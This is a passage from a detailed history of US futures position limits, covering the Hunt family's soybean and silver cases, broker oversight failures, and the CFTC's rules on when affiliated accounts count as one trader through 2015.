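The conflict is more serious for relatives or companies when nobody has yet decided whether they count as one trader. If they pool their reports to stay under a joint limit, they create evidence that they act together. If they don't pool them and a judge later combines their positions, they may have exceeded the limit without any of them knowing the total, and under strict liability their ignorance is no defense. The same problem can arise wherever several holders share a cap, have to track the total themselves and may need to prove that they are independent.

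Someone outside the group could add up the positions instead. Judge Markey noted that the CFTC could immediately get full information about the Hunts' future trades. But if the regulator adds up positions only after trading, it will discover a breach too late to prevent it. Someone would have to check the total before each purchase and tell the trader how much more he could buy under the limit, without revealing who held what.

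Another partial answer is to give pooled information little weight unless someone uses it to coordinate trades. In the Bielfeldt case, the CFTC listed common record keeping and shared access to account information among the signs of an agreement. Gary Bielfeldt, an Illinois broker, could see the accounts of relatives and friends who bought corn in 1993 after hearing his advice. The agency did not find this suspicious because a broker needs such access, and it found no evidence that he used the information to divide trades among accounts. A family that chooses to pool its reports cannot explain the sharing as easily, so the decision helps it only a little.

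### The profits and the missing victims

The CFTC also wanted the Hunts to give up their unlawful profits, a remedy called disgorgement. The Commodity Exchange Act did not mention this remedy, but the majority relied on a 1946 Supreme Court case about illegal rents, in which the justices held that courts keep their usual powers to do justice between the parties unless Congress restricts them. The majority concluded that Judge McGarr could order disgorgement and sent the case back for him to consider whether it was practical.

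The unlawful profit was hard to calculate because only the position above 3 million bushels was unlawful. Suppose a family buys 3 million bushels at $7.00 and later another 3 million at $8.00, then sells everything at $9.00. If the later purchase is the excess, the unlawful profit is $3 million. But futures contracts are identical, so one could equally treat the first purchase as the excess, making the unlawful profit $6 million. Using the average purchase price gives $4.5 million. A judge would then have to divide the amount owed among family members who had bought at different times.

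The Hunts' real trades were much more complicated, with eight defendants, spreads and frequent changes of position. Judge McGarr had called a fair formula "impossible", and Judge Markey agreed. He also argued that there was no unlawful profit to recover. The CFTC had conceded that the family did not affect the price, so in his view each sale would have brought the same price if the Hunts had stayed within the limit.

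That argument is weaker than he thought, because a trader who holds 6 million bushels instead of 3 million makes twice as much from the same rise in price, and the extra gain comes from breaking the limit. But it does explain why victims were hard to find, since nobody had paid too much if the Hunts had not changed the price. The CFTC also had not suggested what the court should do with any money it recovered.

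Some traders who had sold soybean futures short sued the Hunts, claiming that the family's buying had raised the price they paid to close their positions. In June 1979, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed their lawsuit in *Liang v. Hunt*. Judge Decker held that Congress had meant position limits mainly to protect producers and consumers, not speculators from one another, and that private traders could not sue to enforce them. The antitrust claim also failed because the short sellers did not allege that they had bought contracts directly from the Hunts.

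The CFTC had opened a second case in its own administrative court in November 1977, seeking civil penalties and a trading ban. The Hunts tried to stop it, but in *Nelson Bunker Hunt v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1979), issued the same day as the main decision, the Seventh Circuit majority ruled that the Hunts had to let the agency finish before they could appeal. Judge Markey dissented, objecting that the CFTC was litigating the same facts in two places at once.

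The family settled in July 1981 for $500,000, then the largest civil penalty in the CFTC's history, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Hunts of Texas agree to $500,000 soybean fine*. The penalty came to about two cents for each old-crop bushel they had held on April 14, 1977. After 51 months, the agency had failed to make the Hunts give up any of their soybean profits. By then it was also pursuing them over silver.

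## The Hunt brothers' silver, 1979 to 1989

The Hunts had exceeded a federal limit in soybeans, but silver futures had no limit. The contracts had traded in New York since 1933 without federal regulation. Congress created the CFTC in 1974, gave it authority over every futures market, and urged it to regulate silver effectively from the start. A Senate committee suggested hearings on speculative limits for silver.

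Berkovitz (2010), in *Speculative Position Limits and Metals*, recounts why the CFTC decided against limits on silver. Shortly after the 1974 act passed, the outgoing regulator asked the New York and Chicago exchanges for information about their large silver traders, and both refused. In 1976 an advisory committee told the CFTC that limits were of little use and that it should monitor markets more closely instead. The agency's economists took the opposite view in 1977, but the commissioners voted against silver limits that year.

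### What the family held

Bunker and Herbert Hunt began buying silver in the early 1970s, convinced that it was too cheap at about $2 an ounce. They had accumulated about 50 million ounces when the price reached $6.70. The price then fell because Mexico sold 55 million ounces. After 1976 the Hunts kept large futures positions but generally did not take delivery, instead replacing contracts that neared expiry with later ones.

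On July 31, 1979, the two Hunt brothers and a new company, International Metals Investment Company (IMIC), controlled about 123 million ounces of silver. By the end of the year they controlled more than 195 million. About half of that was in futures, roughly 20,000 contracts of 5,000 ounces each, on the Commodity Exchange in New York (Comex) and the Chicago Board of Trade. These figures come from *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a report by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers, including several that carried the Hunts' accounts.

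How large this looks depends on the comparison:

| Position of the brothers and IMIC, end of 1979 | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bullion and futures | Estimated world silver stocks | 15% |
| Futures | Open interest on both exchanges | 9% |
| Futures | Silver certified for delivery on both exchanges | 76% |

The last figure matters most for a squeeze, but it excludes the Conti group, Swiss and Arab investors who were buying at the same time. Berkovitz reports that the Hunts and the Conti group together owned more than half of the deliverable silver in Comex's approved warehouses and were long March 1980 contracts for 122 percent of the stocks there. On those figures, their March contracts entitled them to more than twice as much silver as everyone else held there.

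IMIC, a Bermuda company created in July 1979, did most of the new buying. Trusts for Bunker's and Herbert's children held half of its votes through a holding company, and two Saudis, Ali Bin Mussalam and Mohammed Aboud Al-Amoudi, held the other half. Bunker and Herbert were a director and a vice president between them, but they owned only nonvoting shares, so checking only who held the votes would not have identified either brother.

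The SEC staff counted 21 family members and companies that held or traded silver that winter. Lamar, the youngest brother, held futures for 8.1 million ounces at the end of January 1980, and the smaller family accounts together held another 5.8 million.

The Conti group took its name from ContiCommodity Services, a broker that handled much of its trading. Its members included Naji Nahas and Mahmoud Fustok, who both knew Bunker Hunt through horse racing. In late December 1979 the group owned 28.6 million ounces of bullion, compared with 90.3 million for the Hunts.

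### Twenty brokers, none with the total

The Hunts traded and borrowed through about 20 futures commission merchants, brokers that had to pay the clearing house if the Hunts did not. Yet the SEC staff found that the executives who approved the accounts did not know how much silver the family held at other firms, how much it owed or when its debts fell due. They relied on the Hunts' reputation for enormous wealth instead of insisting on figures from the family or asking one another.

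The Hunts themselves knew their total silver position. Employees of Hunt Energy, the company behind the pooled soybean reports, kept books on the family's positions, margin calls and loans, and confirmed trades with each broker.

Some brokers apparently did not act on all they knew. The evidence comes from a lawsuit by Minpeco, which sold Peru's minerals abroad and had lost heavily by selling silver short. In *Minpeco, SA v. Conticommodity Services, Inc* (1987), a federal court in New York considered whether three brokers had to face trial on claims that they had helped the Hunts. The judge decided only what a jury could reasonably infer, and the brokers denied wrongdoing.

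A jury could infer that by October 1979 the broker Bache knew that the 6,900 contracts it carried for the Hunts were a third of their total. In early September the CFTC asked Merrill Lynch who owned and controlled IMIC. Merrill's representatives said they had no such information, although the firm knew that the Hunts substantially controlled IMIC. Merrill offered evidence that later that month it pressed IMIC to disclose this. At a November hearing, the president of a third broker, ACLI, did not tell Comex about six new accounts linked to the Conti group. He denied any intent to deceive, and there was evidence that ACLI supplied the information afterwards.

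Brokers also had a financial reason not to examine the Hunts' accounts too closely. Hunt-related commissions made up almost 90 percent of the income of Bache's main broker for the family, who also sat on the committee that voted on the family's credit. The Hunts were also helping Bache fight off a hostile takeover. If Bache had added up the family's accounts, it might have had to turn away its most important customer, who could then have gone to a competitor.

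After the crisis, the SEC staff recommended capping how much each broker could risk on one customer or group of related customers. This would protect the broker, but it would not limit the customer's total position, because the family could still hold an enormous amount by spreading it across twenty brokers, each within its cap.

### How rising silver paid for more silver

The Hunts borrowed against their silver to buy more, but while silver prices were rising, their futures brought in much more cash than their loans. Clearing houses pay out futures gains daily, so each $1 rise in the silver price sent about $97 million to the brothers and IMIC. By the end of 1979, Bunker and Herbert had collected about $1.4 billion this way. The family's silver loans rose from $271 million in August to $522 million in mid-January.

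In a simplified example of how the two sources worked together, a trader buys one futures contract for 5,000 ounces of silver at $10 an ounce. When the price reaches $35, the trader has received $125,000 in cash and still holds the contract. If a bank will lend 75 percent of the value of bullion, the trader can use that cash as the deposit on $500,000 worth, or about 14,300 ounces. The trader's exposure is now almost four times the original 5,000 ounces, without having sold anything.

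Then silver falls to $10.80. The trader must pay back $121,000 on the futures contract but has spent the money on bullion. The bullion is now worth about $154,000 and secures a loan of $375,000. Selling it would leave the trader owing $221,000 on the loan, plus the $121,000 on the contract.

The Hunts' position was less extreme because they had other assets and had bought some of their silver very cheaply. But they had withdrawn almost all of their futures gains, so they too had to find new cash as soon as the price began to fall.

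### Emergency limits and the collapse

The exchanges stepped in before the price peaked.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | Chicago sets an emergency limit of 600 contracts, or 3 million ounces |
| January 7, 1980 | Comex sets limits of 500 contracts near delivery and 2,000 in all months |
| January 17 | Silver peaks at about $50 |
| January 21–22 | Both exchanges restrict new positions, and silver falls about $10 to $34 |
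| January 23 | Comex tells brokers to count Bunker, Herbert, Lamar, Herbert's son Douglas and IMIC together |
| March 13 | IMIC tells Merrill it cannot meet a margin call of about $44 million on time |
| March 17 | The Hunts tell Bache they have no cash for a $44 million margin call |
| March 25–26 | The Hunts stop paying their brokers |
| March 27 | Silver falls to $10.80, and brokers sell the Hunts' contracts |

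The Comex limit took effect 16 days before the instruction to combine the Hunts' accounts with IMIC's. Evidence in the Minpeco case suggests that this gap mattered, because Lamar bought more September 1980 contracts while the limit required Bunker and Herbert to cut back. There was also evidence that Bache refused to combine the family's accounts even after Comex had twice told it to.

The Hunts and IMIC had already taken delivery on some of their contracts in late 1979, and they continued to do so from January as more contracts expired. Taking delivery required them to pay for the silver in full. They also bought a very large amount of silver privately from Philipp Brothers, a metals dealer owned by Engelhard Minerals & Chemicals.

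Philipp Brothers had sold about 12,000 futures contracts to hedge its own stock of silver. When silver rose, its stock gained value, but the firm could not collect that gain until it sold the metal, and it had to pay its losses on the futures every day. It feared that a further rise could cost it another $3 billion in cash.

In mid-January 1980, Engelhard agreed to sell the Hunts 28.5 million ounces at about $36 an ounce and took over 5,698 of their futures contracts to offset its own short positions. The deal reduced the Hunts' futures position just after Comex had limited it, but not the total amount of silver they held or had agreed to buy. It also committed them to pay $1.04 billion in installments, including $434 million on March 31.

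The price held between $31 and $38.50 for about six weeks and then collapsed. By March 27 the family's silver loans had reached $1.4 billion, and many banks were refusing to lend to the family. Barclays refused to lend the brothers $100 million partly because a forced sale of so much silver would drive down the price of the bank's collateral.

The brokers' accounting hid the Hunts' losses for a while. The exchanges let most silver futures fall by no more than $1 a day but set no limit on the contract for the current month. Brokers valued the Hunts' accounts at the official prices of the later contracts, although nobody would trade at those prices. On March 14, IMIC's account at Merrill appeared to be worth about $170 million by this method, but it had a deficit of $34 million at the price of physical silver.

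The Hunts could not make the March 31 payment, so they let Engelhard keep 8.5 million ounces they had posted as collateral and gave it a fifth of their interest in oil licenses in the Canadian Arctic. To settle their other silver debts, Placid Oil borrowed $1.1 billion from 13 banks. Placid belonged to trusts for all six of H. L. Hunt's children by his first wife, including two daughters who are not among the SEC's 21 silver traders.

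### Rule 1.61

In April 1980 the CFTC approved the Chicago and New York emergency limits as continuing rules. In October 1981 it adopted rule 1.61, which required exchanges to set a speculative limit in every futures market that had no federal one.

The CFTC's reasoning, which Berkovitz quotes at length, relied heavily on silver. Besides making a general argument about large net positions, the CFTC said that limits on what "any trader or group can own or control" might have prevented the crisis. The words "or group" mattered because a limit on each person would have done little to restrain the Hunts.

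Critics of the proposal asked whether anyone had shown that limits protected markets, and whether events in silver justified a rule for commodities with much larger supplies. The CFTC replied that every market can absorb only so much building and unwinding of large positions, and that general doubts about limits contradicted the findings of Congress and many years of experience. The point about capacity is sensible, but it doesn't show what the limit should be in any particular market. Citing Congress settled whether the CFTC had the authority to set limits, but it didn't answer the critics' question about whether limits protected markets.

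The exchanges had considerable freedom in setting the limits. Rule 1.61 required them to consider the positions speculators customarily held, which risks treating customary positions as safe. In 1984 the CFTC let both exchanges raise their silver limits to 1,500 contracts in the delivery month and 6,000 overall, three times Comex's emergency limits and at least two and a half times Chicago's. Outside the delivery month, softer accountability levels replaced Comex's fixed limit in 1992.

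### The verdict and the settlement

On February 28, 1985, almost five years after the collapse, the CFTC charged Bunker, Herbert and four associates with manipulating silver futures. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80* that the scheme had cost the two brothers more than $1 billion.

Minpeco's lawsuit was the first to reach a jury. In August 1988, after a six-month trial, jurors found Bunker, Herbert, Lamar, IMIC and Fustok liable for fraud and for violating commodities and antitrust law. They also found all but Lamar liable under the federal racketeering statute. The judgment came to more than $132 million. Bunker and Herbert soon filed for personal bankruptcy, and Lamar settled with Minpeco. Another Los Angeles Times article, *All That Glitters*, noted that two class actions for about 17,000 investors were still pending.

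In July 1989 the trial judge upheld the verdict (Lasker, in *Minpeco, S.A. v. Hunt*). That December, Bunker settled the CFTC's case by accepting a $10 million penalty and a ban on all commodity trading. The penalty was the agency's largest up to then and 20 times what the whole family had paid over soybeans, but the CFTC agreed to collect it only after he had paid his multimillion-dollar tax debts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$10-Million Fine Levied on Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1989).

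### A corner or a bet on silver

At the trial, Bunker Hunt called himself an "ordinary kind of guy" and his lawyer presented him as a victim of world events, according to the Kirkus review of a book by Mark Cymrot. Cymrot, who represented Minpeco, called the purchases an assault on the world's silver supplies. Some economists have since sided with the Hunts. Kleit (2018), in *Some Historical Manipulation Cases*, rejects the idea that they manipulated the market.

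The brothers' long record as buyers helps their case. They bought silver at $2 and $3 an ounce, years before anyone could have planned a squeeze for March 1980, and they also tried to acquire silver-mining companies. They acted like people who believed in silver. If they were scheming to make money from a corner, the scheme failed badly.

Whether there was a corner depends on how quickly other silver could reach the exchanges' warehouses. Minpeco's economist, Hendrik Houthakker of Harvard, counted only silver already in the warehouses because he understood, partly from a warehouse official, that preparing other bars for delivery took a few weeks. The defendants produced testimony that it took very little time. If that testimony was right, it is fairer to compare the Hunts' holdings with the world's 1.3 billion ounces, of which they had only 15 percent, than with the warehouse stocks. Judge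 Lasker left the question to the jury, which sided with Houthakker.

Houthakker also estimated that political and economic events alone would have raised the price of silver by one or two dollars, but it rose by about $40. His estimate came from the side seeking damages, but even if it was five times too low, those events would not explain most of the rise.

The Hunts blamed the exchanges for the fall in silver prices, and they had some reason to. Comex's order of January 21 allowed trades only to close existing positions or to hedge. A refiner with silver in stock could still sell new contracts, but a speculator who thought silver was cheap could no longer buy them. Silver dropped about $10 the next day.

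Some exchange governors or their employers also had large short positions, so they stood to gain from lower prices. In 1982 the CFTC's chairman told Congress that a review had found no evidence that would prove any board member had a conflict of interest. This cautious finding does not remove the objection to letting traders write emergency rules when they have a financial stake in the outcome.

But the rule change explains the fall in silver prices in January better than the collapse in March. For six weeks after the change, silver stayed above $30 while the Hunts borrowed, took deliveries and paid for metal. The worst of the collapse came when lenders were refusing them credit. High prices had also reduced industrial demand and brought old silver onto the market, just as they used to bring grain into a town after a corner. The Hunts' buying was probably holding up the price, although credit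 was tightening for everyone that spring.

The brothers probably expected silver to rise and also bought in a way that squeezed the market. An investor worried about inflation could have held bullion or distant contracts. Taking delivery in the most crowded months is harder to explain as a hedge against inflation, though a buyer who distrusted paper promises might also have wanted the metal. A position limit would have applied whatever their motive.

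### Who would have shared one limit

If the emergency limits had been in force from the summer of 1979, one trader could have held at most 2,000 contracts in New York and 600 in Chicago, or 2,600 in total. The brothers and IMIC held about 20,000, nearly eight times that limit. But if each of the 21 Hunt holders had counted as a separate trader, the family could have held 54,600 contracts, and it could have kept its whole position by spreading the contracts more evenly among the holders.

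The outcome therefore depended on which accounts were counted as one trader's. Minpeco, an antitrust case, raised almost the same question, because the defendants argued that the jury should not add up their market shares. Lasker held that a court may combine holdings only if the plaintiff alleges and proves joint action, which requires more than trading in the same way at the same time.

Minpeco's experts had combined 48 accounts, and the defendants disputed 17 of them. The judge agreed that the evidence did not tie all 17 to the conspiracy. He let the damages stand because the disputed accounts made up only about 12 percent of the defendants' alleged December holdings in New York and 2 to 4 percent of those in the February and March contracts.

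| Holder | Evidence of a link to Bunker and Herbert | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Bunker's children | Judge found sufficient evidence of control | Same limit |
| IMIC | Both brothers held office; jury found it liable | Same limit |
| Lamar Hunt | Shared loans and information; Herbert placed an order for him; jury found him liable | Same limit |
| Mahmoud Fustok | Frequent talks about silver with Nahas, who knew the Hunts; jury found him liable | Same limit, but only after a trial |
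| Dale and Gordon Huddleston | Parallel trading only | Separate limits |

Lamar often bought contracts for later months than his brothers did, and he said that taxes explained trades that otherwise looked unprofitable. The two sides' economists disagreed about whether one of his largest trades made financial sense. The brothers' loans to one another are stronger evidence that they acted together, as they were in the soybean case.

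Fustok was even harder to connect to the alleged conspiracy. He attended a dinner in France with Nahas and Bunker Hunt in August, and that autumn he met Nahas at the racetrack every two days and talked about silver. Metals rose from about 1 percent of his investments in June 1979 to more than 90 percent by the following February. But he said he had made up his own mind about silver and that some of the alleged conspirators had cheated him.

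Comex's order of January 23 combined the family and IMIC but did not include the Conti group. More evidence of cooperation emerged on March 26, when Bunker announced in Paris that he and other bullion owners, including members of the group, would issue silver-backed bonds. A Portland State University timeline, *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, treats the announcement as a sign that the two sides had worked together. The market reached its low the next day, more than eight years before the jury's verdict against Fustok.

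That delay would have mattered less than a failure to combine accounts within each group. If an exchange had treated the Hunts as one trader and the Conti group as another, they could have held 5,200 contracts between them, twice the intended limit but far fewer than the Hunts alone held. The Conti group's accounts also needed to be combined, because at least 12 people and companies connected with one of its advisers traded silver through ACLI's Geneva branch. Counted separately, those 12 could have held 31,200 contracts.

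Even if affiliated accounts had been counted perfectly, the limits would have covered only futures on American exchanges. They did not apply to the Hunts' 90 million ounces of bullion, although a smaller futures position would have brought in less cash to pay for it. They also did not apply to purchases abroad. According to Minpeco's evidence, Fustok, IMIC, Bunker and Herbert all applied to open accounts at Swiss Bank Corporation in the same week, and they bought silver in Zurich after Comex imposed its limits.

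## Ownership and control as tests of who is one trader, 1979 to 1999

In June 1979, while its administrative case over the Hunts' soybeans was still pending, the CFTC published a statement of policy on which accounts it would count as one trader's. For another twenty years the tests themselves stayed in the reporting rules for large traders, so anyone who wanted to know which accounts shared a limit had to work it out from instructions for filing reports. In 1999 the agency gave the tests a rule of their own, regulation 150.4. The text, in the CFTC's *Revision of Federal Speculative Position Limits and Associated Rules* (1999), adds accounts together on any one of three grounds:

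- Control: the trader directs trading in the account, directly or indirectly, under a power of attorney or in some other way.
- Ownership: the trader has an ownership or equity interest of 10 percent or more in the account or position.
- Agreement: two or more people trade under an expressed or implied agreement, as the courts found the Hunts had.

A trader can therefore exceed the limit because of contracts that somebody else chose, bought and manages.

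### Why ownership counts without control

The ownership test is older than the Commodity Exchange Act's aggregation clause, which Congress added in 1968. That clause covers control and agreement but does not mention a financial interest. The Commodity Exchange Authority, the CFTC's predecessor, had ruled in August 1957 that a firm had to combine its own trading with any account in which it had a financial interest. A 1961 reporting rule applied the same idea to all traders.

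This history comes from the CFTC's *Aggregation, Position Limits for Futures and Swaps* (2012), which argued that Congress meant to adopt the practice of the agency's predecessor, including its treatment of ownership. A 1968 Senate report gives the argument some support, since it described the bill as writing longstanding interpretations into the act. But the passage the agency quoted covers control and agreement and does not mention ownership either.

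The CFTC also relies on the word "held" in the act, which limits the positions a person holds as well as those the person controls. The agency treats these as separate tests. This reading fits someone who owns an account and lets a broker trade it, but it fits poorly for a shareholder who owns a tenth of a grain company, because the company holds the futures.

The practical reasons for counting ownership are better. If only control counted, the CFTC would have to investigate who made the decisions in every account with an outside owner. An owner could deny directing the trades while using a large stake to influence them. Both the trader and the agency can look up an ownership percentage. The CFTC was also concerned that a person who profits from many accounts may have an unduly large total position, even without any influence over the trading.

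Under the 10 percent ownership test, the CFTC counts equity whether or not it carries votes. Bunker and Herbert Hunt's nonvoting shares in the silver company IMIC would have counted if they came to 10 percent. But the ownership test alone might well not have covered Edward Epperson's wheat, because the account was his and the family described the money from his father-in-law as a loan.

### The 10 percent line and the whole position

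The CFTC based the 10 percent figure in its 1979 statement on its predecessor's experience. The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2013) explains that a stake below 10 percent in an account that somebody else trades is unlikely to bring control, and that an owner could not easily use such stakes to build a large position across several accounts. The agency cited experience rather than any study of when owners begin to influence trading, so 10 percent looks like a workable convention.

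The 10 percent ownership test misses positions held through many smaller stakes. The 1999 limits for Chicago wheat were 3,000 contracts in a single month and 4,000 in all months combined. Someone who owned 9 percent of each of 20 funds, each long 4,000 contracts, would have an economic interest in 7,200 contracts, but none would count toward that person's limit under the test.

At 10 percent, the owner must count everything. The rule requires a trader to "aggregate all such accounts or positions", with no reduction for the share that belongs to others. Suppose an investor has a personal account and owns 10 percent of a trading company:

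| Wheat contracts | July | December | All months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's own account | 2,500 long | None | 2,500 long |
| Trading company | 1,000 long | 2,000 short | 1,000 short |
| Total, counting the whole company | 3,500 long | 2,000 short | 1,500 long |
| Total, counting a tenth of the company | 2,600 long | 200 short | 2,400 long |

The investor is 500 contracts over the July limit, although a proportional count would leave room for 400 more.

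Counting the company's whole position makes sense if the concern is influence, because an owner who can sway the company's traders can affect how they trade all 1,000 of its July contracts. It makes less sense if the concern is one person's potential gain, because nine tenths of the company's profit goes to others. Several people may also have to count the same contracts. If the company had four equal owners, each would have to add its whole position to their own.

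To avoid counting contracts twice, the CFTC's routine surveillance grouped accounts by who controlled them rather than by who owned them. Staff could then decide to combine particular accounts by ownership as well, or demand a report directly from a trader. Owners had to do much of the counting themselves.

### Netting across combined accounts

The limit applies to positions that a person holds or controls "separately or in combination, net long or net short", wording that was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). A trader therefore nets all the combined accounts, first for each delivery month and then for all months. Options also count, as the number of futures contracts whose gains and losses they would currently match. An option on one wheat contract counts as half a contract if it gains 50 cents when the futures price rises by a dollar.

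Because of netting, combining accounts can let a trader hold a larger position in one of them. If one account is long 4,000 contracts and an affiliated account is short 4,000, their combined position is zero. Ignoring the single-month limits, the first account could then grow to 8,000 contracts before the combined position reached the limit of 4,000. But if the affiliate bought back its short position, the combined position would be 4,000 contracts over the limit, even though the first account had not traded. The word "separately" may mean that each account must also satisfy the limit alone, which would prevent this, but the rule is not explicit.

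### Passive investors in commodity pools

A strict ownership test would make ordinary investors count trades they knew nothing about. A commodity pool is a fund that collects money from investors to trade futures. Many pools are limited partnerships, in which a general partner runs the business and the limited partners only put in money. The Commodity Exchange Authority exempted limited partners from the ownership test because it assumed the law barred them from controlling the partnership's trading, so an investor with 30 percent of a pool did not have to count the pool's positions toward their own limit.

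By 1998 the assumption that limited partners were passive looked doubtful. In its proposal for the 1999 rule, *Revision of Federal Speculative Position Limits and Associated Rules* (1998), the CFTC noted that a model partnership law let limited partners advise the general partner without losing their passive status. It had also seen pools in which one limited partner supplied nearly all the money. Such a partner could hold one position directly and another through the pool, and count only the first toward the limit.

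The CFTC proposed to end the exemption for anyone with 25 percent or more of a pool, and for everyone in a pool with ten or fewer participants. Industry groups objected that this would cover pension funds, which used single-investor pools for reasons unrelated to controlling the trades, and firms that put up most of the money for a new pool until customers arrived. The CFTC acknowledged that it had seen the troubling pattern only among pools whose operators were exempt from registering with it. The final rule applied the 25 percent test only to those pools and dropped the test based on the number of participants.

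People connected with a pool's operator got stricter treatment. An operator with 10 percent or more of its own pool always had to count the pool's position. Its principals and affiliates with stakes that large had to do so too, unless they met these conditions:

- The operator enforced written procedures that kept them from learning about the pool's trades and positions.
- They had no day-to-day authority over its trading.
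- Principals exercised only as much control over the operator as their duties required.

The original proposal did not include this exception. Goldman Sachs and others objected that trading advisers kept their positions secret, so investors often could not get the figures they were supposed to add up. In the Hunts' soybean case, Judge Markey had pointed to a similar conflict between obeying a joint limit and staying independent. The CFTC responded by making ignorance a condition of separate counting, so executives had to count the pool's positions only if they could see them. This spared honest firms the conflict, but the CFTC had to rely on companies' internal barriers to sharing information, which it could check only by asking for information.

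### Brokers who trade for customers

Brokers had trouble with the control test. Many customers give a broker discretion, meaning authority to trade without asking first. If a broker's employees ran trading programs for hundreds of customers, the firm arguably controlled all those accounts and would have had to keep their positions and its own under a single limit.

The 1979 statement let a broker count customer accounts separately if it only supervised the trader who ran them and that trader made decisions independently of the broker's other accounts. To judge independence, the CFTC considered the customer's contract, the advertising, the broker's agreement with the trader, how closely the broker supervised, whether the program's decisions were confidential, and whether the trader relied on the broker for market information. An investment of more than 10 percent by the broker was a warning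 sign, as was a pattern of similar trades. From 1991 CFTC staff applied the policy to separate companies within a financial group, and the 1999 rule confirmed this.

The exemption applied even in the spot month. That is defensible because the contracts belonged to many different customers. If the programs were independent, no single owner could use all the contracts to corner the market.

### One fund with several outside managers

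A pension fund might divide its money among five trading advisers, none of whom knows what the others are doing. One may buy wheat while another sells it. But the fund owns all five accounts, so under the ownership test they share one limit. An adviser might have to turn down a trade because of a competitor's position that the adviser is not allowed to see.

In 1988, after two petitions, the CFTC created an exemption for funds that used independent account controllers, outside managers who trade without the client's day-to-day direction, but it declined to abolish the ownership test. Each manager had to stay within the limit, but the fund's total could exceed it except in the spot month. Under the 1999 wheat limits, five managers who all bought could together hold 20,000 contracts, but only 600 in total in the spot month.

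The CFTC wanted to accommodate professional managers without letting one owner accumulate a large position in the spot month. Well before delivery, the main danger is that one person decides to build or unload a huge position, and five managers who make separate decisions for one fund behave more like five traders than one. Near delivery, ownership matters more, because the fund could squeeze the shorts no matter which manager had bought the contracts. The spot-month limit probably burdened pools little, since the CFTC had observed that they generally stayed out of the market during that month.

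However, five independent advisers who follow the same price trends could all buy at once, and each would still have a separate limit. A later rule addressed one version of this problem, in which a trader invests in several accounts with identical strategies.

To qualify, the fund could keep only as much control as its legal duty to supervise required. Managers had to trade independently of the fund and of one another, without knowing one another's decisions, and most had to register with the CFTC. A manager affiliated with the fund also needed a separately developed trading system, a separate location and written procedures to keep trading information apart.

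The agency widened the exemption in stages:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Pool operators and similar entities may apply, with documents showing that their managers are independent |
| 1991 | Trading advisers become eligible |
| 1992 | Applicants no longer need approval in advance |
| 1999 | Banks, trust companies, savings associations, insurers and separately organized affiliates become eligible |

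In a 1990 letter, CFTC staff said the agency had at first excluded trading advisers because the exemption was unprecedented and the agency wanted time to study its effects. In 1991 the agency reported that it knew of no harm to the markets, but it still turned down investment banks and others because, it said, the exemption was for those who traded professionally for clients.

In 1999 the CFTC also refused to extend the exemption to divisions within a single company. Two equally separate trading desks could therefore be treated differently depending on whether their parent had set them up as legal entities. Thomas Flavin had disregarded legal separation in the Corn Products case, but an affiliate now needed it to qualify for the exemption and also had to prove that it traded independently.

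### Owners with no say over trading

These exemptions covered brokers, funds and financial companies. A manufacturer that owned 15 percent of a grain merchant had no comparable exemption, even if it had no influence over the merchant's trading. In 1988 the CFTC had acknowledged that some owners held more than 10 percent of several unrelated accounts in circumstances that "clearly exclude the owner from control". It asked for comments on a broader exemption for passive investors but did not adopt one.

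The rule can do more than reduce how much such an owner can trade. Energy companies told the CFTC in 2012 that a passive investor would have to monitor another firm's trades during the day and involve itself in that firm's management to keep their combined positions within the limit. If so, the rule would push independent firms to coordinate their trading, which the agreement test is meant to detect.

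The CFTC replied that control is hard to monitor and that owners could exploit a test based on control alone. The Kent and silver cases support this, since both depended on disputed evidence about who was acting together. Ownership is usually already documented, although traders can hide it too by using relatives' names, as Arthur Cutten did.

The difficulty of proving control is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the owner, but a weaker reason to refuse to hear the owner's evidence. Under the exemption for outside managers, ownership was already the starting point, and a fund could show that someone else made the decisions. The case for denying a manufacturer the same chance was mainly administrative, because the CFTC would have to check more claims of independence with each new class of owners. The agency preferred to add classes one at a time, and it did not extend this kind of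 relief to owners of ordinary companies until 2016.

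## When affiliated companies may count separately, 2011 to 2026

The CFTC took five years and several drafts to decide when the owner of an ordinary company could leave that company's futures out of its own total. In November 2011 it adopted new position limit rules that largely kept the old aggregation policy. They added exemptions for underwriters of securities and for owners who would break federal law by sharing trading information, and a ban on spreading one position across funds with the same strategy. The CFTC proposed amending the aggregation provisions in May 2012, but a federal court struck down all the new rules that year. In November 2013 the agency issued a new draft much like the 2012 version.

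### From an application to a notice

The 2013 draft drew a line at 50 percent ownership. Someone with 10 to 50 percent of a company could count separately as soon as they filed a notice saying that the two businesses traded independently. Someone with more than 50 percent had to apply to the CFTC and wait for an answer, with no deadline for the agency to give one. Besides showing that the company traded independently, a majority owner had to meet these conditions:

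- The owner did not include the company in its consolidated financial statements and had no duty to do so.
- Each of the owner's representatives on the company's board attested that they did not control its trading.
- The company's futures were all bona fide hedges, or its other positions came to no more than 20 percent of any limit.

The CFTC reasoned that majority ownership is a sign of control, and that a person with majority stakes in several companies could build an unduly large total position. Businesses replied that corporate groups do not work this way. MidAmerican Energy Holdings told the agency that a parent may own all of a company and still take no part in its daily business. Others said a trading firm could not operate while waiting indefinitely for permission.

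Senator Carl Levin thought the draft was already too generous. He argued that if notices took effect on filing, the CFTC would find it virtually impossible to check in time whether one company controlled another's trading. He wanted no exemption for stakes above 10 percent or, failing that, a ceiling of 25 percent and a review before any exemption began.

In September 2015 the CFTC sided with the businesses. It dropped the application requirement and let every owner use the notice, even one holding 100 percent. It argued mainly that a large position disturbs prices through the decisions of whoever trades it, so an owner who does not control the trading adds little danger. It also accepted that counting the positions together could force a parent to monitor and coordinate companies it had set up to run separately, as energy companies had complained in 2012.

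Most comments on the 2015 revision were favorable, but three public policy groups opposed it. Occupy the SEC objected that the company filing the notice, rather than the regulator, would decide whether its positions had to be combined. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy warned that a parent could get around the limit by creating subsidiaries.

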